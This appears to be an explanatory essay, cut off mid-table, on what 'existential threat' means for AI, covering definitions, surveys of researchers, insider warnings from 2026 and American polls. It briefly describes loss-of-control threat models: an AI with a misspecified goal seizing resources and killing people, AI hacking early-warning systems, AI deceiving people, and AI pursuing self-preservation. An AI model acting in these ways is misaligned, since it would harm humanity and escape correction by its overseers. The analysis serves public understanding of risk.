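# Can "Is AI an existential threat?" be answered? What researchers, policymakers and the public mean by the question

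## What "existential threat" means

Two people can agree on exactly what artificial intelligence (AI) will do and when, yet answer "Is AI an existential threat?" differently because they mean different things by "existential threat". Suppose a newspaper owner and a philosopher who studies human extinction both expect AI to bankrupt most newspapers and kill nobody. The owner may well say yes, because newspapers will cease to exist, while the philosopher will say no.

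Researchers have written about existential risks from AI since at least the early 2000s. The question reached a much larger public in September 2026, when fears of an existential threat to humanity "overtook the public discourse" (Higgins, 2026, *AI threats and risk are changing how we see the technology*). Many of the people who now ask it don't know the technical definitions. These sound odd to newcomers, which many people who know them forget.

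### Ordinary uses

In everyday English, an existential threat is a threat to the existence of almost anything. Dictionary.com's entry for *existential threat* lists countries, ideologies, businesses and technologies. The phrase began to spread between the 1960s and the 1980s, perhaps because of nuclear weapons, and took off in the 1990s and early 2000s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, commentators called terrorism an existential threat to the West. In 2019 Joe Biden called Donald Trump an existential threat to American values, and Mark Zuckerberg used the word "existential" for a plan to break up his company. A threat can be existential in this sense even if nobody would die, since even a state can cease to exist while most of its citizens live on.

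People use the phrase in the same way about AI. In October 2026 Yahoo's chief executive, Jim Lanzone, called AI search an "existential issue" for publishers. He reasoned that search engines used to send readers to the websites they crawled, whereas AI search engines use the same material to answer readers directly (Katz, 2026, *Yahoo CEO Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Publishers*). Three months earlier the editor-in-chief of Reuters, Alessandra Galloni, had warned that AI is an existential threat to journalism unless publishers receive fair payment (Katz, 2026, *Reuters Editor Warns AI Poses 'Existential' Threat to Journalism*).

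The remedy a speaker proposes usually shows which sense of "existential threat" they mean. Lanzone wants AI companies to restore referral traffic, which would not prevent human extinction.

### Technical definitions

The technical sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A major recession or a world war fought with conventional weapons can be global but "endurable", since humanity can recover from it. An existential risk is global and "terminal", meaning that the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

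*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) revised the definition to cover any risk that intelligent life from Earth will suffer "premature extinction" or will lose, severely and for good, its "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because all life will presumably end eventually for physical reasons, and nobody wants to count that as a disaster to prevent. The word "desirable" matters even more, as discussed below.

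The philosopher Toby Ord gave a shorter definition in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*: "An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." A risk counts as existential if it could lead to such a catastrophe. His definition does not mention extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), a philosopher's survey of the possible definitions, treats Ord's version and Bostrom's as essentially equivalent.

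Under all these definitions, an existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and existential risk is the chance of such an event. Harm from which humanity could recover does not count, however large it is. The chance of large but recoverable harm is usually called catastrophic risk, although laws set their own thresholds.

Many people use the term more narrowly to mean extinction, the death of every human being. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), finds this usage more common. It cites the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose website referred to a risk that "threatens the existence of our entire species". Bostrom observed in 2013 that most discussion had covered only extinction. The narrow reading has the advantages of fitting the word "existential"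 and requiring no judgment about which futures are good. Greaves expresses some sympathy for the complaint that many cases under the broad definition are "not obviously about the existence of anything". But she objects that the narrow reading leaves out outcomes that would be similarly bad, such as a nuclear war after which technological civilisation never returns.

Whether a world dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. In one scenario, a small group controls the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and uses it to rule the planet. Most people survive but live badly. Someone who uses "existential" to mean extinction would say that no existential catastrophe has happened, however long the regime lasts. For Bostrom, the answer depends on how long it lasts. He classed a "Nazi-style Reich lasting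 for a decade" as endurable, though extremely horrible, and a stable, repressive world government as existential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, calls the stable case an "unrecoverable dystopia". A citizen of a democracy that the regime abolished would rightly call it an existential threat in the ordinary sense from the first day.

Greaves considers a harder case, a dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. Whether it has destroyed humanity's potential depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best future still possible, the potential remains, because the good future could still happen. If it means expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability), nearly all of it is gone. If the good future is worth 100 and the dictatorship 0, then after the takeover the best possible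 future is still worth 100, but the expected value is 1. Greaves thinks the chance of overthrow is too small to stop the case from counting as a catastrophe, so she favours expected value. That seems right, but people who use Ord's exact words can still disagree about such cases.

The narrow reading also includes some cases that the broad one may not. Bostrom's definition concerns Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include machines. Greaves writes that the replacement of humans by AI need not be a catastrophe, provided that the AI has the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. If every human died and machines carried on, a person who means human extinction would call the result existential at once, while a person who follows Bostrom to the letter would first have to know whether the machines were conscious and happy. If they had no conscious experience, Bostrom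 would count the result as existential because nobody would be there to enjoy an otherwise rich future.

### How AI could bring it about

The best-known route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Bostrom's example from 2002 is a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. Its makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The scenario requires only a goal that consumes resources and enough power to pursue it, not malice. Bostrom assumes the machine would have that power, and much of the dispute is about whether it would. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026) that an out-of-control system could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early warning systems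 and so convince people to start a nuclear war. He stressed that these fears do not concern current systems. Others reject the scenarios altogether, including Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, who calls them "sci-fi" in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

In the case of misuse, the AI does what its users want, and they want to cause harm. Russell thinks this is the higher risk "in the next year or two", and gives a terror attack as an example. ABC News describes a more extreme scenario from a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND, in which attackers create novel pathogens in a laboratory and release them in many places. Humans, rather than autonomous AI, oversee and carry out the attack. The report also concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in command and control, though this might change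 if militaries build AI into decisions about using them. Most misuse would fall well short of an existential catastrophe, since humanity would recover from even a very deadly terror attack, but a world dictatorship created through misuse might be one.

In a slow erosion of human control, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because those that do outcompete those that do not. Eventually people no longer control anything important and cannot get that control back. This scenario involves no attack and perhaps no single bad decision. The end state, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, is usually called disempowerment. In 2002 Bostrom described a related scenario, one of several he called "whimpers", in which evolutionary pressure gradually wears away the things people value. In 2013 he added economic competition among large numbers of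 machine intelligences. He wrote that a whimper might take a long time to play out, but that early choices could put civilisation on a track that is hard or impossible to leave. This route is the hardest to forecast because a gradual catastrophe, unlike a sudden one, may have no specific date.

### The 2023 statement

The most widely quoted sentence on the subject does little to settle what "existential threat" means. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award in computer science, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Statement on AI Risk* explains that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that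 a succinct statement might make this easier.

The sentence attracted signatures because it was short, but its brevity also left the main questions open. It specifies extinction but gives no probability. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could sign it, as could someone who puts it at one in two, because even a small chance of losing everyone may deserve priority. (Bostrom made a similar point about existential risk from all causes in 2002. He thought an estimate below 25% would be misguided, but added that even 1% would merit very serious attention.) The sentence also gives no date and doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so a signatory may fear terrorists with AI or AI that escapes control.

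The Center for AI Safety's statement compares extinction from AI with nuclear war only in how much of the world's attention they deserve. The headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", goes further and compares the sizes of the two risks. In *'Will AI Kill Us All?' Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, Cheng (2026) thinks the real need is oversight of the companies that build AI models. He finds whether AI will kill everyone "less relevant" than why it is taking so long for someone to do something about it. But how much oversight is justified presumably depends in part on how large the danger is.

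### Median and conditional probability

Some people do specify an outcome, a probability and a period. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, said publicly that AI could kill all humans and put the risk at more than 10% over the next decade.

The median is the middle answer when a group's answers are ranked from lowest to highest. If five people put the risk of extinction at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5%. The average is 15.6%, about three times as high, mostly because of one person's answer. The median therefore gives little information about the highest and lowest answers.

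A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another happens. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction this century *if* somebody builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance that somebody will. Her overall probability of extinction by this route is half of 10%, or 5%. Ben accepts the same 10% but sees only a 10% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, so his overall figure is 1%, even though he and Ana agree about how dangerous the technology would be. Bostrom uses conditional probability to warn against very small estimates. An analysis may put the chance of a disaster at almost nothing, but the chance that the analysis is seriously flawed may be much larger. If it is flawed, the disaster may be fairly likely, so most of the risk can come from the possibility of error.

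### How a question can fail to have an answer

A question can have no answer because its words are ambiguous, because no observation could settle it, or because the answer depends on values. The following steps check the question about AI for each of these problems.

Ambiguity is the easiest problem to fix. Lanzone and Hubinger can both be right, and they have nothing left to argue about once each says what is under threat. The case of a world dictatorship takes longer to settle, because people may have to discover that they disagree about "potential" before they can say which meaning they want.

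Observing whether the threat was real is a harder problem. Greaves points out that if the dictatorship arrived and looked permanent, an observer soon afterwards could not be certain that it was. Extinction would leave nobody to record the result. Survival would be only weak evidence against a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe, since the forecaster also expected to survive. Bostrom counts the first atomic bomb as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that it could not have done so, but a risk in his sense depends on what people knew at the time. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". Bostrom concedes that no rigorous statistical method yields precise probabilities for such scenarios, but denies that this makes the risk negligible.

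Calling something an existential threat involves a value judgement, because "threat" implies that the outcome would be bad and the 2013 definition uses the word "desirable". Bostrom accepts that existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion". Greaves notes that some people doubt whether early human extinction would be enormously bad, for instance because of what humans do to other species. Bostrom also considers a smooth transition to a far better form of life that comes eighty years from now, after almost everyone alive today has died. He writes that if a desirable future has to include the people who are alive now, the delay would itself be a major existential risk, even though most people would call the outcome a triumph.

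## What AI researchers mean by the question

Overlapping groups of AI researchers answered different questions in two surveys, so the results can both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. In one survey, at least half of the respondents put the chance that AI ends humanity, or does something about as bad, at 5% or more. In the other, only 3.4% named existential risk when asked what worries them most about AI.

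### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people answered. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but has apparently not published the results, so the 2023 figures are still the ones to use.

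Nearly every respondent answered two questions that mentioned extinction. In the first, which was the same for everyone, they were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist at some point, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then said how "positive or negative" they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run", by dividing 100% probability among five outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

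Each respondent got one of three versions of the second question at random. The general version read "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly ..." Another version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording.

| Wording | Respondents | Median | Mean |
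|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact of HLMI, share given to "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The control question describes a special case of the general one, because if humans die out from failing to control AI systems, AI advances have caused their extinction. A special case can't be more probable than the whole, but the people who got the control question gave higher answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error (roughly, the size of gap that random assignment alone would typically produce). Nobody contradicted themselves, since nobody saw both versions. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine,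 and so makes it seem more likely.

The hundred-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and did not change the median, so either respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century or they paid little attention to the period. The HLMI question produced the lowest mean, which is puzzling because respondents had to assume that the most powerful kind of AI will exist, and this should raise the estimates of anyone who doubts that it will. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have lowered their estimates for the worst one. Some may also think that disempowerment would not be extremely bad.

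The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. One in ten respondents put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 25% or more, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. So it's misleading to write that "researchers think there is a 5% chance", because researchers don't agree on a number. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so the answers don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists.

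Wording had a much larger effect on the dates respondents predicted than on the median, which moved between 5% and 10%. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question asked about every *occupation* instead, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is presumably made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are almost 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why.

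The median extinction estimates may be a little too stable. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the medians on the two extinction questions asked in both rounds did not change. If respondents based their risk estimates on how they expected AI to develop, we might expect those estimates to change after such a large shift. Perhaps many respondents use "5%" to mean something like "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

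These answers don't show how likely researchers think literal extinction is, as Grace admits in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She chose the wording because she was interested in any outcome that would effectively end humanity, even if some humans survived, so respondents gave a single probability for extinction and disempowerment combined. She adds that the share for extinction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. The combined question suits someone who uses "existential" in Bostrom's broad sense, but it does not support the headlines of January 2024, which according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

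### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Respondents answered in their own words rather than giving probabilities. The team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, or about 126.

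The size of that share depends partly on how the answers were sorted. The full table, which Karanam published in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, has separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). The team put one respondent's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable under disempowerment, although permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe on the broad definition. Adding these four categories to the existential threat category gives 12%. That is too high, because some answers fall into more than one category and many worries about safety or control concern smaller harms. A figure near 3% is appropriate if "existential" means extinction, but the broad definition calls for a higher one, perhaps twice as high.

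The 3.4% should also be compared with the other categories, the largest of which got only about 11%. Environmental harm got 1.3% and privacy 4.0%, and it would be strange to conclude that the other 96% of AI researchers don't care about privacy. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not", but respondents could name only one worry. The answers therefore show how many researchers are more concerned about existential risk than about anything else, not how many are concerned about it at all.

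A researcher might be nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation and also think there is a 5% chance that it will destroy humanity. In the Expert Survey, her answer would contribute to the median of 5%. In the UCL survey, she would be counted under misinformation. The Expert Survey contains evidence that many researchers are like her. Grace and colleagues also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% said the same of AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Much the same worries came top in the UCL survey.

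Still, a person who weighs a harm by its size as well as its probability should find a 5% chance of everyone dying far worse than a certainty of more misinformation. Such a person might be expected to name it as a worry, but few researchers did. One explanation is that a question about worries makes researchers think of what they deal with at work. Another is that few of them hold the 5% as a belief outside surveys, and they gave that figure because they were asked for a number. The 5% deserves to be taken at face value if the first explanation is right and deserves much less weight if the second is, but neither survey can show which is right.

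O'Donovan and colleagues do not think researchers should be asked for such numbers. They argue that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and diversity of opinion in the field, and treats researchers as having privileged access to the future. The first complaint seems to me to apply better to the headlines, which quote only the median, than to the survey itself, whose published answers range very widely.

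The second is stronger. Someone who knows how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily know how a civilisation would respond to a disaster, and Grace and colleagues themselves write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

### People who work on AI safety

People who study existential risk for a living give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a summit of leaders in the field, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median is five times the one Grace and colleagues found for a similar outcome and period.

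The two figures are not quite comparable, because the question at the summit did not mention AI. At least one respondent was thinking mainly of dangers such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another would not count a loss of power as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give very different numbers.

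Most of the gap probably comes from who was asked. People who think the risk is negligible are unlikely to spend their careers trying to reduce it, so a group of safety leaders would give a high median whether or not the risk was high. Selection may also lower the median among AI researchers in general, since people who expect AI to kill everyone might not want to help build it.

An earlier survey shows how much wording matters even within a small group of specialists. In 2021, 44 people who worked on long-term questions about AI answered two questions about the chance that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was too little technical research on AI safety, and 30% when it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. These answers are consistent, because someone who thinks AI could go wrong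 however much research people do should give a higher number to the second question. Neither question mentioned extinction, so neither figure is an estimate of the probability that AI kills everyone.

Around the same time, 75 people from a similar but wider set of organisations gave a median of only 10% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their question included misuse, which should have made the figure higher. The mix of respondents probably explains part of the difference. Of the people who named their employer in the survey of 44, nearly a fifth worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism, and their median on the second question was 70%. In the survey of 75, the share was about 2%. The answer format may also have mattered. The 44 wrote down a number, while the 75 chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which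 may have made low answers seem normal.

Disagreement between specialists and other researchers may also come from what each group has read. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This is one of the basic arguments for expecting a loss of control over AI. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts, although 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

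The arguments may persuade people who hear them, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern and gave the same warning. Their respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. Separating the two explanations would require surveying the same people before and after they read the arguments.

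### Smaller catastrophes and slower development

Some recent surveys seem to be about existential risk but measure something else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's answers and reasons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk they rated at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. "Dangerous capabilities", such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or design weapons, came highest at 21.5%.

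"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths would be about one person in eight thousand, and an ordinary recession can cost far more than $100 billion. An expert could therefore give all 24 catastrophic risks a high probability and still think extinction practically impossible.

The percentages can't be added up into an overall probability either, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Treating the 18 risks as independent, each with exactly a 10% chance, would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030, but that calculation ignores the overlap. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, and warn that small changes to the severity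 scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. The comparison between scenarios may be more useful. With what they call pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%, so the panel evidently thinks much of the danger depends on what people do.

Other surveys ask what should happen to AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one.

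There may well have been a large shift towards caution, but the two results are hard to compare. Choosing the pace that would make one most optimistic is different from favouring a halt, and the two groups of respondents may differ. Wanting to slow down also doesn't imply a particular estimate of existential risk. One researcher might want more time because of unemployment or cyberattacks, and another who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might oppose a slowdown for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

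Petitions are even weaker evidence of what researchers in general think. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown itself. They described a "real risk" that AI capabilities would outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so some senior staff share the concern. But the list of signatures doesn't show how many of their colleagues saw the statement and disagreed.

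### Non-response, wording and funding

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took the 2023 survey. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. A larger sample does not correct this non-response bias.

The UCL survey is more exposed to this problem. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts the same survey's rate at 4%. The 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey, while the 4% matches the 4,260 responses that the UCL team analysed. The Expert Survey's 15% also includes everyone who gave any answer, so the fair comparison is with the 7.6%.

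Grace's team tried to keep opinions from affecting who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions on extinction. The team also used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes in both directions, but they make up only about a tenth of the field, so their lower response rate can't have changed the overall results much.

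Respondents who could barely remember thinking about or discussing smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. This is the best evidence that worried researchers did not produce the overall median, since people who had given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

That check does not address the opposite possibility, that sceptics chose not to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions, though Grace doubts that the share is so high.

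A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. On the HLMI question, 57.8% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Suppose that a tenth of the non-respondents were sceptics who would all have answered below 5%, and that the rest resembled the respondents. The share at or above 5% would then fall to about 53%, and the median would not change. For the median to drop below 5%, about one non-respondent in six would have to be such a sceptic. That is more than AI Impacts' poll suggests, but the poll is too small to rule it out.

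Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Paying people and sending reminders can't make up for this omission, because they only affect people who were invited. Mitchell also suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, which fits the lower response rate among highly cited researchers.

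The complaints about wording are harder to answer with statistics. Dietterich objects that some questions told respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. The HLMI question did so, but the three on extinction did not, and their medians were as high or higher. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. One version did name a general cause, the inability to control AI, and it produced the highest answers. A fuller description might raise the estimates by making the scenario vivid, or lower them by showing how many things would have to go wrong. In a separate study, college graduates gave far lower estimates when they were shown examples of other rare events.

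Critics also point out that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, funded the 2023 survey. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members treat AI as a leading existential risk. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please any one funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. The first point depends on the other funders' views of AI risk. Readers can judge the wording without trusting anyone's motives, because the questions and anonymised answers are public.

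Dietterich's most basic objection is that he doubts most respondents carefully analyze the risk before they write down a number, a problem that would remain even if the survey were perfectly worded and everyone answered it. Grace largely accepts this and calls the answers rough estimates, but she argues that they disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. She is right on that narrower point. Even if every researcher who ignored the invitation thinks the risk is zero, more than 1,500 people who had recently published at leading AI venues gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

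## What the public means by the question

In American polls in 2026, 78% of people saw some risk of AI destroying humanity, 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and 6% of voters counted AI among their two most important issues. These results are compatible because thinking something is possible, worrying about it, expecting it and wanting politicians to prioritize it are different attitudes. Much of the confusion about what the public thinks comes from quoting a figure for one of these attitudes as if it measured another.

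### The warnings of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, his argument was narrower than many summaries of it. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

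Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied within a day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years. Axios printed the three posts together in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

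Coxon, Hubinger and Marks made different claims, though they are easy to read as one message. Coxon reported what other people believe could happen by about 2030. Hubinger gave his own probability that every human would die by 2036. Marks gave no probability and included outcomes other than extinction. News reports then added more figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set Hubinger's estimate beside one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

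Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within days, though one person can account for several views. Earlier resignations over safety had attracted far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference mostly to timing, because a majority of Americans had come to oppose data centres earlier that year. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not help in judging whether he was right.

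People drew very different conclusions from the posts. Some suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said she was "shocked" but that some of it could be "PR and marketing", according to GDN Online. That suspicion fits Coxon poorly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, but this isn't evidence about the motives of colleagues who stayed. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, read the posts as an admission that a company was building a weapon it might not be able to control. He doesn't believe that the current kind of AI agent can become superintelligent on its own. Nathan Lambert, who writes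 the newsletter Interconnects, considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He complains that people use "existential risks" to mean very different things.

Axios offers another explanation for the panic. People inside an AI company can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but people outside heard "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment". They would react in much the same way if Boeing's head of safety announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

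This account explains well where such numbers come from, but it doesn't show that the public misheard. A passenger who believes a plane has a 10% chance of crashing has the same reason to stay off it whether the figure comes from crash statistics or from an engineer who doesn't know how safe the plane is. The difference matters more to the engineer, because further research can greatly raise or lower an estimate based on ignorance. Hubinger also seems to have meant his post at least partly as an alarm, since he gave the number and then admitted that his company had no plan. If people misunderstood him, it was more likely about timing. He described the risk from existing models as "low" and was worried about what AI might become if it started to improve itself.

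### What the polls asked

A week after Coxon's post, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on how large they thought the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. News reports seem to disagree on the results. *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that 78% saw some risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a lower figure, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) gives "about two thirds".

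All three describe the same answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% chose "almost certain", 20% a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Another 15% saw a small risk, bringing the total to 78%, and 7% saw none. The headline writers supplied the words "fear" and "terrified". The question was about the size of the risk, and people can think a risk is moderate without being afraid of it.

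The reports also differ on what the 17% are almost certain of. Sputnik says they think the destruction of humanity is almost certain to happen, while Landymore says they are almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity. These claims are very different, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might well be almost certain that it could happen. The 17% can't safely be quoted as the share of Americans who expect extinction until it has been checked against the question respondents saw.

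Other pollsters asked different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern at the end of September, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* asked about harm to people, not the end of humanity. Two polls asked what people think is likely. Yahoo and YouGov ran one in October 2025, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the other, which surveyed 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. YouGov had asked about both concern and likelihood in April 2023. In the table, only the words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

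| Poll | Subject of the question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned | Concern |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Which is more concerning, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it | 52% humans, 33% agents | Concern, by cause |
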